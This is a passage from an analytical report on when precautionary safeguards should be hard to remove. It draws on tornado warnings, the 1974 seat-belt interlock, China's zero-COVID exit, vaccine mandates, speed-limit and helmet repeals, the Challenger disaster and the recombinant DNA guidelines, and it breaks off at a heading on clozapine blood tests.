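Tornado warnings are better than terror alerts for studying compliance because they call for a specific action, such as going to the basement. The National Weather Service has issued them since 1953 (Simmons and Sutter, *Tornado Warnings*, 2011). About three in four are false alarms, so they are a good test of whether people stop obeying a precaution that is usually unnecessary. They aren't ratchets, though, because each warning ends by itself, usually within the hour.

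The false-alarm ratio is the share of tornado warnings that are not followed by a tornado. Of every 100 warnings, 75 are false alarms. Forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, so if each of the 25 correct warnings covers one tornado, about 11 others strike without warning.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for how strong the tornadoes were, how often they came and how much notice people had, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common.

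Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states, then looked up the previous five years of warnings in each person's county. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning.

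People who estimated the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings in their own area put it at 39% on average, when the real average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the local record. People in this region are therefore unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of false alarms, since they haven't noticed most of them. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, and 38% said they would second-guess it. Relief and gratitude were the feelings that increased most when a tornado didn't arrive.

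People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having taken shelter or collected supplies. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it may just reflect memory. Someone who took shelter during a false alarm will remember it better than someone who slept through it.

The designs of the two studies explain much of the disagreement. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are the outcomes that matter and don't depend on anyone's memory. But deaths depend on more than whether people obey warnings, so their conclusion depends on having allowed for everything else that could make tornadoes deadlier in areas with many false alarms. Lim and colleagues asked about behaviour directly but had to rely on people's own accounts. Some people will have overstated how well they responded, and the survey could not include those who ignored a warning and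 died.

The surveys also covered a narrower range of false-alarm rates. In most of the southeastern counties nearly all warnings were false, and the difference between a rate of 80% and one of 95% may not matter much to someone deciding whether to take shelter. The average county had only 12 or 13 warnings in the five years. If 88% of its warnings are false in the long run, chance alone could produce a five-year rate anywhere between about 70% and 100%. That much noise would hide a modest effect, though it is somewhat reassuring that the estimates, if anything, leaned towards more action where false alarms were frequent.

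Lim and colleagues list other studies on both sides. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people across the country and agreed that people's impressions of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. But they found that people were less likely to protect themselves where the actual ratio was higher. If that is right, compliance can fall without anyone consciously losing trust in the warnings, perhaps because people copy neighbours who don't take shelter. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the Weather Service.

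This last finding matters to anyone who hopes to restore credibility by warning less, because fewer false alarms usually mean more missed tornadoes. Forecasters have made that trade anyway. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one forecaster said their skill had not changed but they now used "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in reducing false alarms.

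### The car that would not start

The best-known safety rule to collapse in a public revolt is the American seat-belt interlock requirement, which lasted about a year. Regulators required the interlock on cars of the 1974 model year, and it stopped the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passengers had buckled up. Drivers had beaten the earlier warning buzzers by knotting the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), regulators expected the interlock to stop both tricks.

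The seat belt interlock in 1974 cars seems to have increased belt use, at least while it was connected. Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* cites a study in which people in these cars were 41% more likely to wear their belts than people in 1973 cars with only a buzzer. But the seat sensors could mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger, and then the car would not start. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes how many owners tampered with the system, which in some cars only required pulling out a plug.

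Congress received many angry letters. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House had voted 339 to 49 to kill the requirement, and a ban became law on 27 October 1974. The text preserved in the U.S. Code (2009) barred any safety standard from requiring or allowing a manufacturer to comply by using either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Regulators settled for a warning light that lasted four to eight seconds.

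The interlock case clearly shows how opposition to a hated rule can lead to the loss of useful ones. The buzzer was milder and cheaper than the interlock, and a longer one might have persuaded some drivers without stopping anybody's car, but Congress got rid of it too. Time reported that few members seemed to realise their amendment would also harm the prospects of the air bag, which the Department of Transportation wanted to make mandatory and which promised to be much more effective.

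The seat-belt rule was abandoned because it was intrusive, a problem that faulty sensors made worse, and not because it was permanent. It was only about a year old, and the reason for it still held, since people still weren't wearing their belts. An exit criterion would not have calmed a driver whose car wouldn't start because there was shopping on the seat.

The ban itself then worked like a ratchet in reverse, keeping limits on a safeguard in place for decades. Congress did not let manufacturers use interlocks to meet federal standards again, or drop the eight-second limit on buzzers, until 2012. The electronics that annoyed drivers in 1974 are long obsolete, but as of late 2024 regulators still could not require an interlock, according to the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*.

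### Zero-COVID ends in a day

From January 2020, China tried to stop nearly all coronavirus transmission with its zero-COVID policy of compulsory masks, quarantine, mass testing and regional lockdowns. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, date a slight easing to 11 November 2022 and the major one to 7 December, when the government lifted everything the policy had prescribed, including mild measures such as masks as well as the lockdowns. By 19 January 2023, about nine in ten people had caught the virus.

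*Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to count the dead. Chinese authorities confirmed about 81,000 deaths, all in hospitals. Other researchers had no access to national death records, so they used whatever indirect evidence they could find to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times.

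| Basis of the estimate | Months covered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches for mourning and funeral terms | December to February | 713,000 |
| Obituaries, city dwellers only | December and January | 917,000 (425,000 to 1.45 million) |
| A national survey about deaths in the family | December and January | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries and web searches, people aged 30 and over | December and January | 1.87 million (715,000 to 4.43 million) |

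Fung and colleagues rated all four as having a high risk of bias. The estimates differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway. The lowest is based on about 24,400 ordinary deaths a day, while the survey-based one implies about 21,800. With the survey's figure, the lowest estimate would rise from 713,000 to about 950,000. Some models of the epidemic itself produced much lower estimates. One projected 153,000 to 249,000 deaths by applying death rates from South Korea and Hong Kong, while Du and colleagues estimated 1.41 million.

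The official count is almost certainly far too low for the whole wave. About 1.35 million people would normally die in China in two months, so 81,000 extra deaths would be a rise of only 6%. Two studies that used death registers, for a town and a district of Shanghai, found that deaths reached about two and a half times the expected number. Shanghai may not be typical, but it would have to be very unusual for the national rise to be only 6%.

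These figures compare the wave with no wave at all, so they overstate the harm done by ending the policy suddenly. China would have had to let the virus in at some point. Suppose the wave killed a million people, and six months of preparation, mainly vaccinating more old people, would have cut the risk of death by 30%. Then the sudden exit caused 300,000 of the deaths, and the other 700,000 would have happened even with the preparation. The real percentage is unknown. The government did have some warning. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* cites an earlier forecast of 1.3 to 2.1 million deaths if the policy ended abruptly.

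The policy also saved lives while it lasted. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the study that used funeral searches, estimates that about 1.48 million fewer people died during the policy's 35 months than would have in normal times. Subtracting the deaths in the wave leaves a net saving of 767,000 lives. The researchers acknowledge that an index of web searches is an imprecise measure.

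Zero-COVID is a poor example of a precaution that had outlived its purpose, since it was holding back the wave of infections that followed when it ended. The threat had changed, because the Omicron variant was reportedly spreading across the country despite large lockdowns, and China's own vaccines worked less well against it. The measures were also expensive and extremely intrusive. Street protests broke out in late November, but the first easing came about two weeks earlier, so the protests cannot fully explain why China abandoned the policy.

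Permanence may have done its damage in another way, because officials who treat a policy as indefinite have little reason to prepare for its end, and preparing openly might look disloyal. China did not authorise foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens even after its domestic ones proved weaker against Omicron. That is consistent with having no exit plan, but national pride or industrial policy would explain the decision just as well.

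### Did vaccine mandates put people off other vaccines?

People who resent one precaution might refuse other, voluntary ones because of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. Rains and Richards (2024), in *US state vaccine mandates did not influence COVID-19 vaccination rates*, looked for reactance in the United States, where some states had required certain groups, such as state employees, to be vaccinated against COVID-19 and others had banned such requirements.

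CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* describes a study in which Rains and Richards compared 19 states that had vaccine mandates with 22 that had banned them. Weekly COVID-19 vaccination did not change significantly when a mandate began, though the researchers acknowledged having too little data to detect a small effect. Fewer people in the mandate states took the voluntary booster, and fewer adults and children had a flu vaccine. They concluded that mandates could reduce the uptake of other vaccines.

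That conclusion depends on a statistical adjustment for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, pointed out that the mandates may themselves have changed that rate. When he removed the adjustment, all three results reversed, and the mandate states had significantly more boosters and flu vaccinations than the others.

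Adjusting for the COVID-19 vaccination rate can mislead. Suppose 70% of people in each of two states have had the vaccine. In the state without a mandate, all 70% wanted it. In the state with one, 65% wanted it and another 5% complied to keep their jobs. The adjustment treats the two populations as equally willing, but people in the mandate state were less keen on vaccines even before the mandate. Fewer of them will get a flu vaccine, and the mandate will wrongly appear to have put them off.

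Rains and Richards replied with new analyses that also adjusted for attitudes to vaccine requirements in January 2021 and for flu vaccination before the pandemic, and their results held. But they kept the disputed adjustment, and Fitzgerald's *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"* (2024) reports that removing it reversed every result again. He does not claim that mandates made people keener on flu vaccines. States that mandated vaccines differ from states that banned mandates in politics, income and much else, so the results don't show what a mandate causes, with or without the adjustment.

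The imaginary example assumes that mandates raised vaccination, but the evidence on that is mixed too. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found increases of about 3 to 6 percentage points among the workers covered. Pharmacy Times reported on a study of nine American cities where vaccine mandates for restaurants and other indoor venues did not raise uptake, possibly because people could eat in the next town.

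Experiments avoid the problem of comparing unlike states, but most of them measure what people say they will do. In surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found that anger at a mandate could lower people's intention to have a flu vaccine. The American experiments in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* found no such effect, and people prone to reactance responded to a requirement at least as well as everyone else. *A Psychosocial Critique of the Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that interviews with British care-home staff, who had faced dismissal if they refused the COVID-19 vaccine, revealed more resistance to flu vaccination afterwards. Presumably, a threat to someone's job provokes more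 resistance than reading about a mandate in a survey.

Some backlash seems real, though its size is unknown. It is weak evidence about ratchets because governments lifted the COVID-19 mandates as the pandemic declined. If people turned against other vaccines, they were reacting to compulsion, and probably to the party that imposed it. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* reports that governors' orders banning proof-of-vaccination rules increased COVID-19 vaccination. People may resist vaccination less when nobody is pushing them, or they may listen to a governor from their own party.

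Older and more useful vaccine rules have since come under pressure. American states considered more than 300 vaccine bills in 2019, 809 in 2021, 594 in 2022 and 690 in 2023, according to the *2025 State Vaccine Related Legislation Report* (2025) from AIM, an association of immunisation managers. Some of those bills would have helped vaccination, and many never passed. Families USA's *An Advocate's Guide to Vaccine Access* (2026) reports that measles vaccination among children starting kindergarten fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in 2025. These figures are at least consistent with the fear that a disliked rule can undermine related rules.

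West Virginia, however, does not fit the chain, because compliance was high when its school vaccine rule came under attack. It was one of five states that excused children only for medical reasons, which made its rule among the strictest in the country. KFF's *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children* reports that in 2023–24 the state also had the highest vaccination rates and the fewest exemptions. In January 2025 its governor ordered religious and personal exemptions anyway, and the order went to court.

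### Strict rules that nobody remembers

A strict rule that collapses makes a better story than one that lasts for sixty years, so anyone who argues from famous cases will overestimate how often strict rules collapse. Suppose 100 rules can never ease and another 100 can, and ten of each collapse. Permanence has then made no difference, but a writer looking for permanent rules that collapsed will still find ten. A fair test would follow both kinds of rule from the day they began, before anybody knew how they would end.

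Forecasters have issued tornado warnings for more than seventy years, although most of the warnings are needless. The Delaney Amendment, the 1958 ban on substances that cause cancer in animals, also lasted for decades. Nearly thirty years after it passed, it still stopped the FDA from reclassifying a cosmetic dye.

Age does not seem to have made the rules in this report more likely to end in wholesale abandonment.

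| Safeguard | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | About 1 year | Congress banned it, along with long buzzers |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | About 2½ years | The company dropped it but kept its existing safeguards |
| Zero-COVID | Almost 3 years | The government lifted all its measures at once |
| Colour-coded alert | 9 years | The government replaced it with alerts that expire |
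| Shoe removal at airports | Almost 19 years | The government ended it but kept the limit on liquids |
| ALARA | 55 years | The NRC has proposed to remove it but keep the dose limits |

Of the six cases, only the interlock and zero-COVID brought other rules down with them, and both were young. If permanence slowly eroded a rule's credibility, the old rules should have been the ones to do this. Six cases prove very little, though, and hated rules tend to be dropped early, so only tolerable ones last. Still, ordinary people met both the interlock and zero-COVID every day and could not ignore them.

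Tornado warnings send most families to the basement for an hour now and then, but families could not see the burden of the Delaney Amendment because it fell on manufacturers. They also don't see the burden of dose limits for radiation workers or statistical thresholds for new drugs. Few people know these rules exist, so they can hardly lose faith in them, and the rules can stay too strict for a very long time without provoking anyone to repeal them.

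## When is it right to make a safeguard hard to remove?

A rule's durability is a drawback only if the rule should be repealed. Defenders of precautionary ratchets cite permanent harms and constant pressure for repeal. They also argue that governments ignore genuine warnings more often than they act on false ones.

American helmet laws show how quickly a safeguard can disappear when it is easy to remove. By 1975, 48 of the 50 states required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. That year Congress stopped the federal government from withholding highway money from states without such a law. *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of states still requiring helmets for everyone at 19.

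### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists their standard argument for caution about permanent losses. Suppose a town can drain a marsh for farmland but could never restore it. The farmland would be worth $20 million in the first decade and $100 million after that. The marsh is worth $10 million in the first decade, and its value after that depends on whether it protects the town from floods. There is a 30% chance that it does, which would make it worth $200 million, and a 70% chance that it doesn't, which would make it worth $20 million. Hydrologists will know which within ten years.

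| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 20 + 100 | $120 million |
| Keep the marsh forever | 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 | $84 million |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then drain | 10 + 100 | $110 million |
| Wait ten years, then drain only if the marsh is ordinary | 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 | $140 million |

The town should wait for the hydrologists before deciding whether to drain the marsh, although it should drain it if it had to decide for good today. The hydrologists' answer is worth $30 million to the town if it waits, and the delay costs $10 million in the first decade, so waiting is $20 million better than draining now. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible step.

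Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows why the information can never have a negative value. If *D* is the later value of the farmland, *V* is the later value of the marsh and E means the average over what might happen, then

E[max(*D*, *V*)] ≥ max(*D*, E[*V*]).

The left side is the average result of choosing after learning *V* ($130 million here), and the right side is the best average result the town can get by choosing before learning it ($100 million). The left side can't be smaller, because a town that learns something useless can still make the choice it would have made without it. This is true even if no one dislikes risk.

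Being able to wait and learn also justifies acting on weak evidence. If the town had to make a permanent choice today, it should keep the marsh only if the chance of flood protection were above 50%. If it can keep the marsh for now and decide after learning more, a chance above 10% is enough.

But keeping the marsh forever is the worst plan in the table. Waiting is valuable only because the town will drain the marsh if it proves ordinary, so the argument supports a safeguard that ends once the town finds out. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

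Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Hydrologists can study a marsh without draining it. But some safeguards, such as a ban on a drug, prevent people from gathering evidence that could justify removing them. In those cases, a small trial is usually better than waiting.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where both the spending on emissions cuts and the warming itself may be irreversible. The value of waiting to learn more can also count against adopting a safeguard. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more for a year at over 75% of what they would otherwise have paid for the improvement.

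Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversible harm is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. It is more useful to ask how long the harm would take to undo. Sometimes people can answer that before they know what the harm is. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of fourteen hazards that authorities were slow to control, chemists knew early on that the gases that later damaged the ozone layer were new, long-lasting and certain to spread everywhere. Nobody had thought of an ozone hole, but chemists could have worked out that any problem the gases caused would take many years to go away.

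### How often are precautions false alarms?

Making precautions hard to remove would be a bad policy if most of them turned out to be unnecessary. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked 88 cases in which somebody had called a precaution needless and found that only four were genuine false alarms.

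To find cases for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of works. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

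The four false alarms were all American:

- the Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted, in case a blight again destroyed much of the harvest
- the mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- the cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, from 1977
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and in about another third the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, and cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

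The list is a collection of complaints, not a sample of regulations, so "4 out of 88" is not the rate at which regulators err. Still, critics presumably picked good examples. If we leave out the unsettled cases and those that failed for other reasons, roughly 29 of the alleged false alarms were real risks and four were not, so about one in eight was a false alarm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that many of the "real" risks were not real. He objected that the count treated a risk as real because nobody knew of a safe threshold, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions about it. The standard for ruling out a suspected risk was also so demanding that the count would find few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner compare it to the standard of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which by then had judged only one substance probably not carcinogenic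 to humans.

A bigger limitation is that the count measures only whether a hazard existed, and a rule can address a real hazard and still be far too strict. Radiation causes cancer and some new drugs are useless, so neither ALARA nor the FDA's statistical threshold would qualify as a false alarm, however much harm either did. The count is fairly good evidence that regulators seldom invent dangers, but poor evidence on the more common complaint, that they overreact to real ones.

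The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to wait. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have let the government decide later whether to use it. Other officials thought distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. So the government went ahead and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

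The mistake ended quickly because the flu season settled the question. Hansen and Tickner think officials worry too much about false alarms, but they still recommend designing every precautionary decision so that regulators can revise it as they learn more.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The European Environment Agency found that governments took many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century, to act on credible warnings. Inspectors and doctors began warning about asbestos in 1898, but no one used the available techniques to monitor workers' health systematically.

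British officials' handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", makes it easy to sympathise with ratchets. According to the OECD, senior officials realised as soon as vets diagnosed the first cases in 1986 that BSE might endanger people, but kept this from the public. The government later reassured people that there was no evidence of harm. But it didn't begin researching whether cows passed the disease to their calves, which they did, until 1989, and nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply.

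These stories have a selection problem, like stories about strict rules that collapse. The European Environment Agency's editors collected cases in which authorities had acted too late. They also asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. A collection chosen this way can't show how often authorities act too late or take unnecessary precautions.

Most of the cases also involve safeguards that governments adopted too late rather than removed too early, so the cases support acting sooner, not making safeguards hard to remove. Making removal hard may even delay adoption, because an industry has more reason to fight a new restriction if it expects the restriction to last forever.

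The clearest exception is antibiotics in animal feed. In the 1960s a British expert group, the Swann Committee, foresaw many of the later problems with resistant bacteria. Others then weakened its conclusions by relying only on what science had established precisely. The European Union banned four of these antibiotics as growth promoters in 1998. A rule that kept the committee's advice in force until somebody answered its concerns might have done a lot of good.

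### How exceptions become normal

When a safeguard prevents every accident, the people it protects see only its inconvenience. Even if they don't abolish it, they may make an exception, find that nothing goes wrong, and make another.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalisation of deviance. The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but after some flights engineers found that it had damaged them. They studied the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. With each safe return, they came to see further damage as more normal.

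The night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against flying in such cold weather, because cold stiffens the boosters' rubber seals. Their managers overruled them. A seal failed and seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures and had gradually redefined what counted as normal through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

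Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before this one. If each had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, all 24 would still have succeeded about 38% of the time. So nobody could tell from this reassuring record whether the shuttle was safe or very dangerous.

Refusing all exceptions would be a mistake, because exceptions also help people discover that a rule is too strict. The problem at NASA was that each exception became the baseline for the next. An engineer who compares damage with the original design, rather than with last month's damage, can see how far the standard has moved.

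### What happened when states removed safeguards

The best evidence for defenders of hard-to-remove safeguards comes from counting deaths and injuries after a repeal. In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel during an oil embargo. A National Research Council committee later estimated that the limit was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year in 1983. A rule ending the limit once it was no longer needed to save fuel could have removed it while it was still saving lives.

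Congress let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates in 1987 and gave them back full control of speed limits in December 1995. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, compared death rates per mile across the states from 1993 to 2017, allowing for the general trend, unemployment, the share of young people and seat-belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths on interstates and freeways (between 5.5% and 11.5%) and 2.8% more on other roads. That amounts to 36,760 extra deaths over the 25 years, or 3.8% of the total.

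Nearly two-thirds of these deaths were on the other roads, where the link is weaker and a state's maximum limit often did not apply. Farmer also couldn't allow for differences in road improvements or safety campaigns, and an institute funded by insurers published the study. But Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, used a different model and reached a similar estimate of 12,545 extra deaths from 1995 to 2005, compared with about 15,700 in Farmer's figures for those years. A few researchers disagreed, including Lave and Elias, who argued in 1994 that the earlier increase to 65 mph had reduced deaths overall because police could move to more dangerous roads.

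A state that raised its speed limit would have had trouble noticing the harm. Farmer found that, other things being equal, interstate death rates were falling by about 3% a year, so three years after a 5 mph increase, the rate would still have been slightly lower than before it.

None of this proves that the states were wrong. A driver who can hold 70 mph instead of 65 saves 6.6 minutes every 100 miles. Suppose one person dies for every 200 million miles driven on an interstate. An 8.5% increase in that rate would mean one more death for every 2.4 billion miles, over which drivers would save nearly 300 years of travelling time. Traffic would reduce that saving considerably, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the time is worth a life. But the figures do show that repeal led to more deaths, which officials could easily have overlooked.

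Michigan's partial repeal of its helmet law let riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet from 13 April 2012 if they had extra insurance. Carter and colleagues compared the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after, using police reports on 7,235 riders in crashes and hospital records for 1,094 of the injured.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Riders in crashes who wore a helmet | 93% | 71% |
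| Riders in crashes who died | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Hospital patients with head injuries | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Hospital patients who needed neurosurgery | 3.7% | 6.5% |

The unchanged death rate is surprising, because unhelmeted riders had 1.84 times the odds of dying after adjusting for alcohol, speed limits and other factors. At that ratio, the fall in helmet use should have caused about 20 more deaths among the roughly 3,600 riders who crashed in a year. Deaths in two such years would typically differ by about 15 by chance alone, which could have hidden most of the increase. The study also measured deaths per crash, so it would miss any harm from people riding more once they could ride without a helmet.

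Reinstating a safeguard after repealing it may not restore the protection it gave. Louisiana repealed its helmet law in 1999 and brought it back in 2004, but the death rate did not return to its earlier level. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* reports 134 motorcycle deaths in Pennsylvania in 2002, the year before the state's repeal, and 205 in 2005. But motorcycle deaths were rising nationwide in those years, which could explain much of what happened in both states.

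### How much extra protection do unequal stakes justify?

The following calculation, devised for this report and not based on data, shows how large a margin someone should add to the best estimate if they think a missed hazard is much worse than a needless restriction. It uses the assumptions of the earlier model of upward drift, where σ is the typical error of one review, except that the institution averages all *n* reviews and then adds the margin.

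Suppose each unit of protection too little costs *k* times as much as each unit too much. At the best margin, adding slightly more would cost as much as it saved. This happens when the chance of having too little protection is 1/(*k* + 1), or 10% if *k* is 9. The average of *n* reviews typically misses by σ/√*n*, and a normally distributed error falls more than 1.28 times its typical size below zero 10% of the time. So

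best margin = 1.28σ/√*n*.

If too little protection is 999 times as bad as too much, the 1.28 becomes 3.09. The table compares these margins with the average excess under a rule that lets the level rise but never fall.

| Reviews so far | Best margin at 9 to 1 | Best margin at 999 to 1 | Average excess if the level may only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28σ | 3.09σ | 0 |
| 2 | 0.91σ | 2.19σ | 0.56σ |
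| 3 | 0.74σ | 1.78σ | 0.85σ |
| 6 | 0.52σ | 1.26σ | 1.27σ |
| 10 | 0.41σ | 0.98σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 0.13σ | 0.31σ | 2.51σ |

The one-way rule gives no margin at the first review, when the institution knows least, and keeps adding protection as the need for a margin falls. For the balcony railing that should be 100 centimetres high, the best height after ten reviews would be about 102 centimetres at 9 to 1 and 105 at 999 to 1, but the one-way rule would set it at nearly 108. At that point, the average loss from errors is nearly three times as large under the one-way rule as under the shrinking margin at 9 to 1, and about one and a half times as large at 999 to 1.

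So under these assumptions, even extremely unequal stakes justify starting with a wide margin and reducing it as evidence accumulates, rather than adopting a ratchet.

### When the margin should not shrink

More reviews don't help if they all make the same mistake. Companies may have paid for every study, or every laboratory may have used the same faulty test. Findings written by the same AI system could share errors too. If the shared error has a typical size of τ, the best margin at 9 to 1 becomes

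1.28 × √(σ²/*n* + τ²).

With τ equal to half of σ, the margin after ten reviews is 0.76σ instead of 0.41σ, and it never falls below 0.64σ. At 999 to 1, the margin after ten reviews is 1.83σ, more than the one-way rule provides. A regulator who suspects the evidence is biased therefore has good reason to resist loosening a rule, but she would do better to commission a different kind of study than to repeat the same one.

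Old reviews also mislead when the danger is growing. If the right level of protection rises by 0.2σ between reviews, the average of ten reviews is 0.9σ below the current level, more than twice the 0.41σ margin. An AI developer whose models become more capable every few months has this problem, so it should give recent tests much more weight. Good results for last year's model are a weak reason to relax the safeguards on this year's.

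The case for making a safeguard hard to remove is strongest when a single lapse could cause a permanent loss. The calculation assumes that the institution can correct a mistake at the next review, but nobody can undo the draining of a marsh. Developers can keep asking for permission and have to win only once, so if the town follows whatever the latest review recommends, the most lenient review decides the outcome. The lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54σ too low, which is the upward drift in reverse.

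Suppose the marsh should stay, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly recommending that the town drain it. Over ten reviews, the chance of at least one wrong recommendation is about 40%. If the town will drain the marsh only when two independent reviews both recommend it, the chance that this happens at least once in ten pairs of reviews is about 2.5%.

The extra protection doesn't have to make the rule permanent. Suppose instead that the marsh is ordinary and each review has an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. Requiring two reviews to agree lowers the chance of approval at each attempt from 80% to 64%. The town then needs about 1.6 attempts on average instead of 1.25, so farmers wait a little longer for land that was safe to drain.

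## How have safeguards been removed without losing safety?

Safeguards that are hard to remove need not be permanent. Regulators and hospitals have sometimes lifted strict safeguards and nobody detected a disaster afterward, though in some cases they were not well placed to detect one.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of containment, ranging from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through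 gloves.

Evidence for loosening the rules arrived within a year. In June 1977, experts at a workshop agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium most laboratories used, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The steps that followed included two rounds of proposals, 60 days of public comment and a hearing (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). The NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978, 18 months after the workshop. Its director, Fredrickson, called this a "long struggle" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

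The new guidelines also set out a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a revision, the NIH published it for comment, an advisory committee voted on it in public, and an official made the final decision. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months until August 1982. In January 1980, for example, it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

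The NIH added more outsiders to its advisory committee as it loosened the rules. The committee had begun as 14 scientists, who were in effect judging rules for their own profession. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. It also helped that the guidelines were not a statute. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none passed. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, loosening them might have required another act of Congress, as it did with the Delaney Amendment.

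Talbot reported that by 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating a hazard. But Talbot worked for the NIH, which had loosened the rules, and whether anyone finds a hazard depends partly on how hard people look. Although the NIH funded experiments on the risks, it didn't propose a plan for them until April 1979, after the first major loosening.

### Blood tests for clozapine

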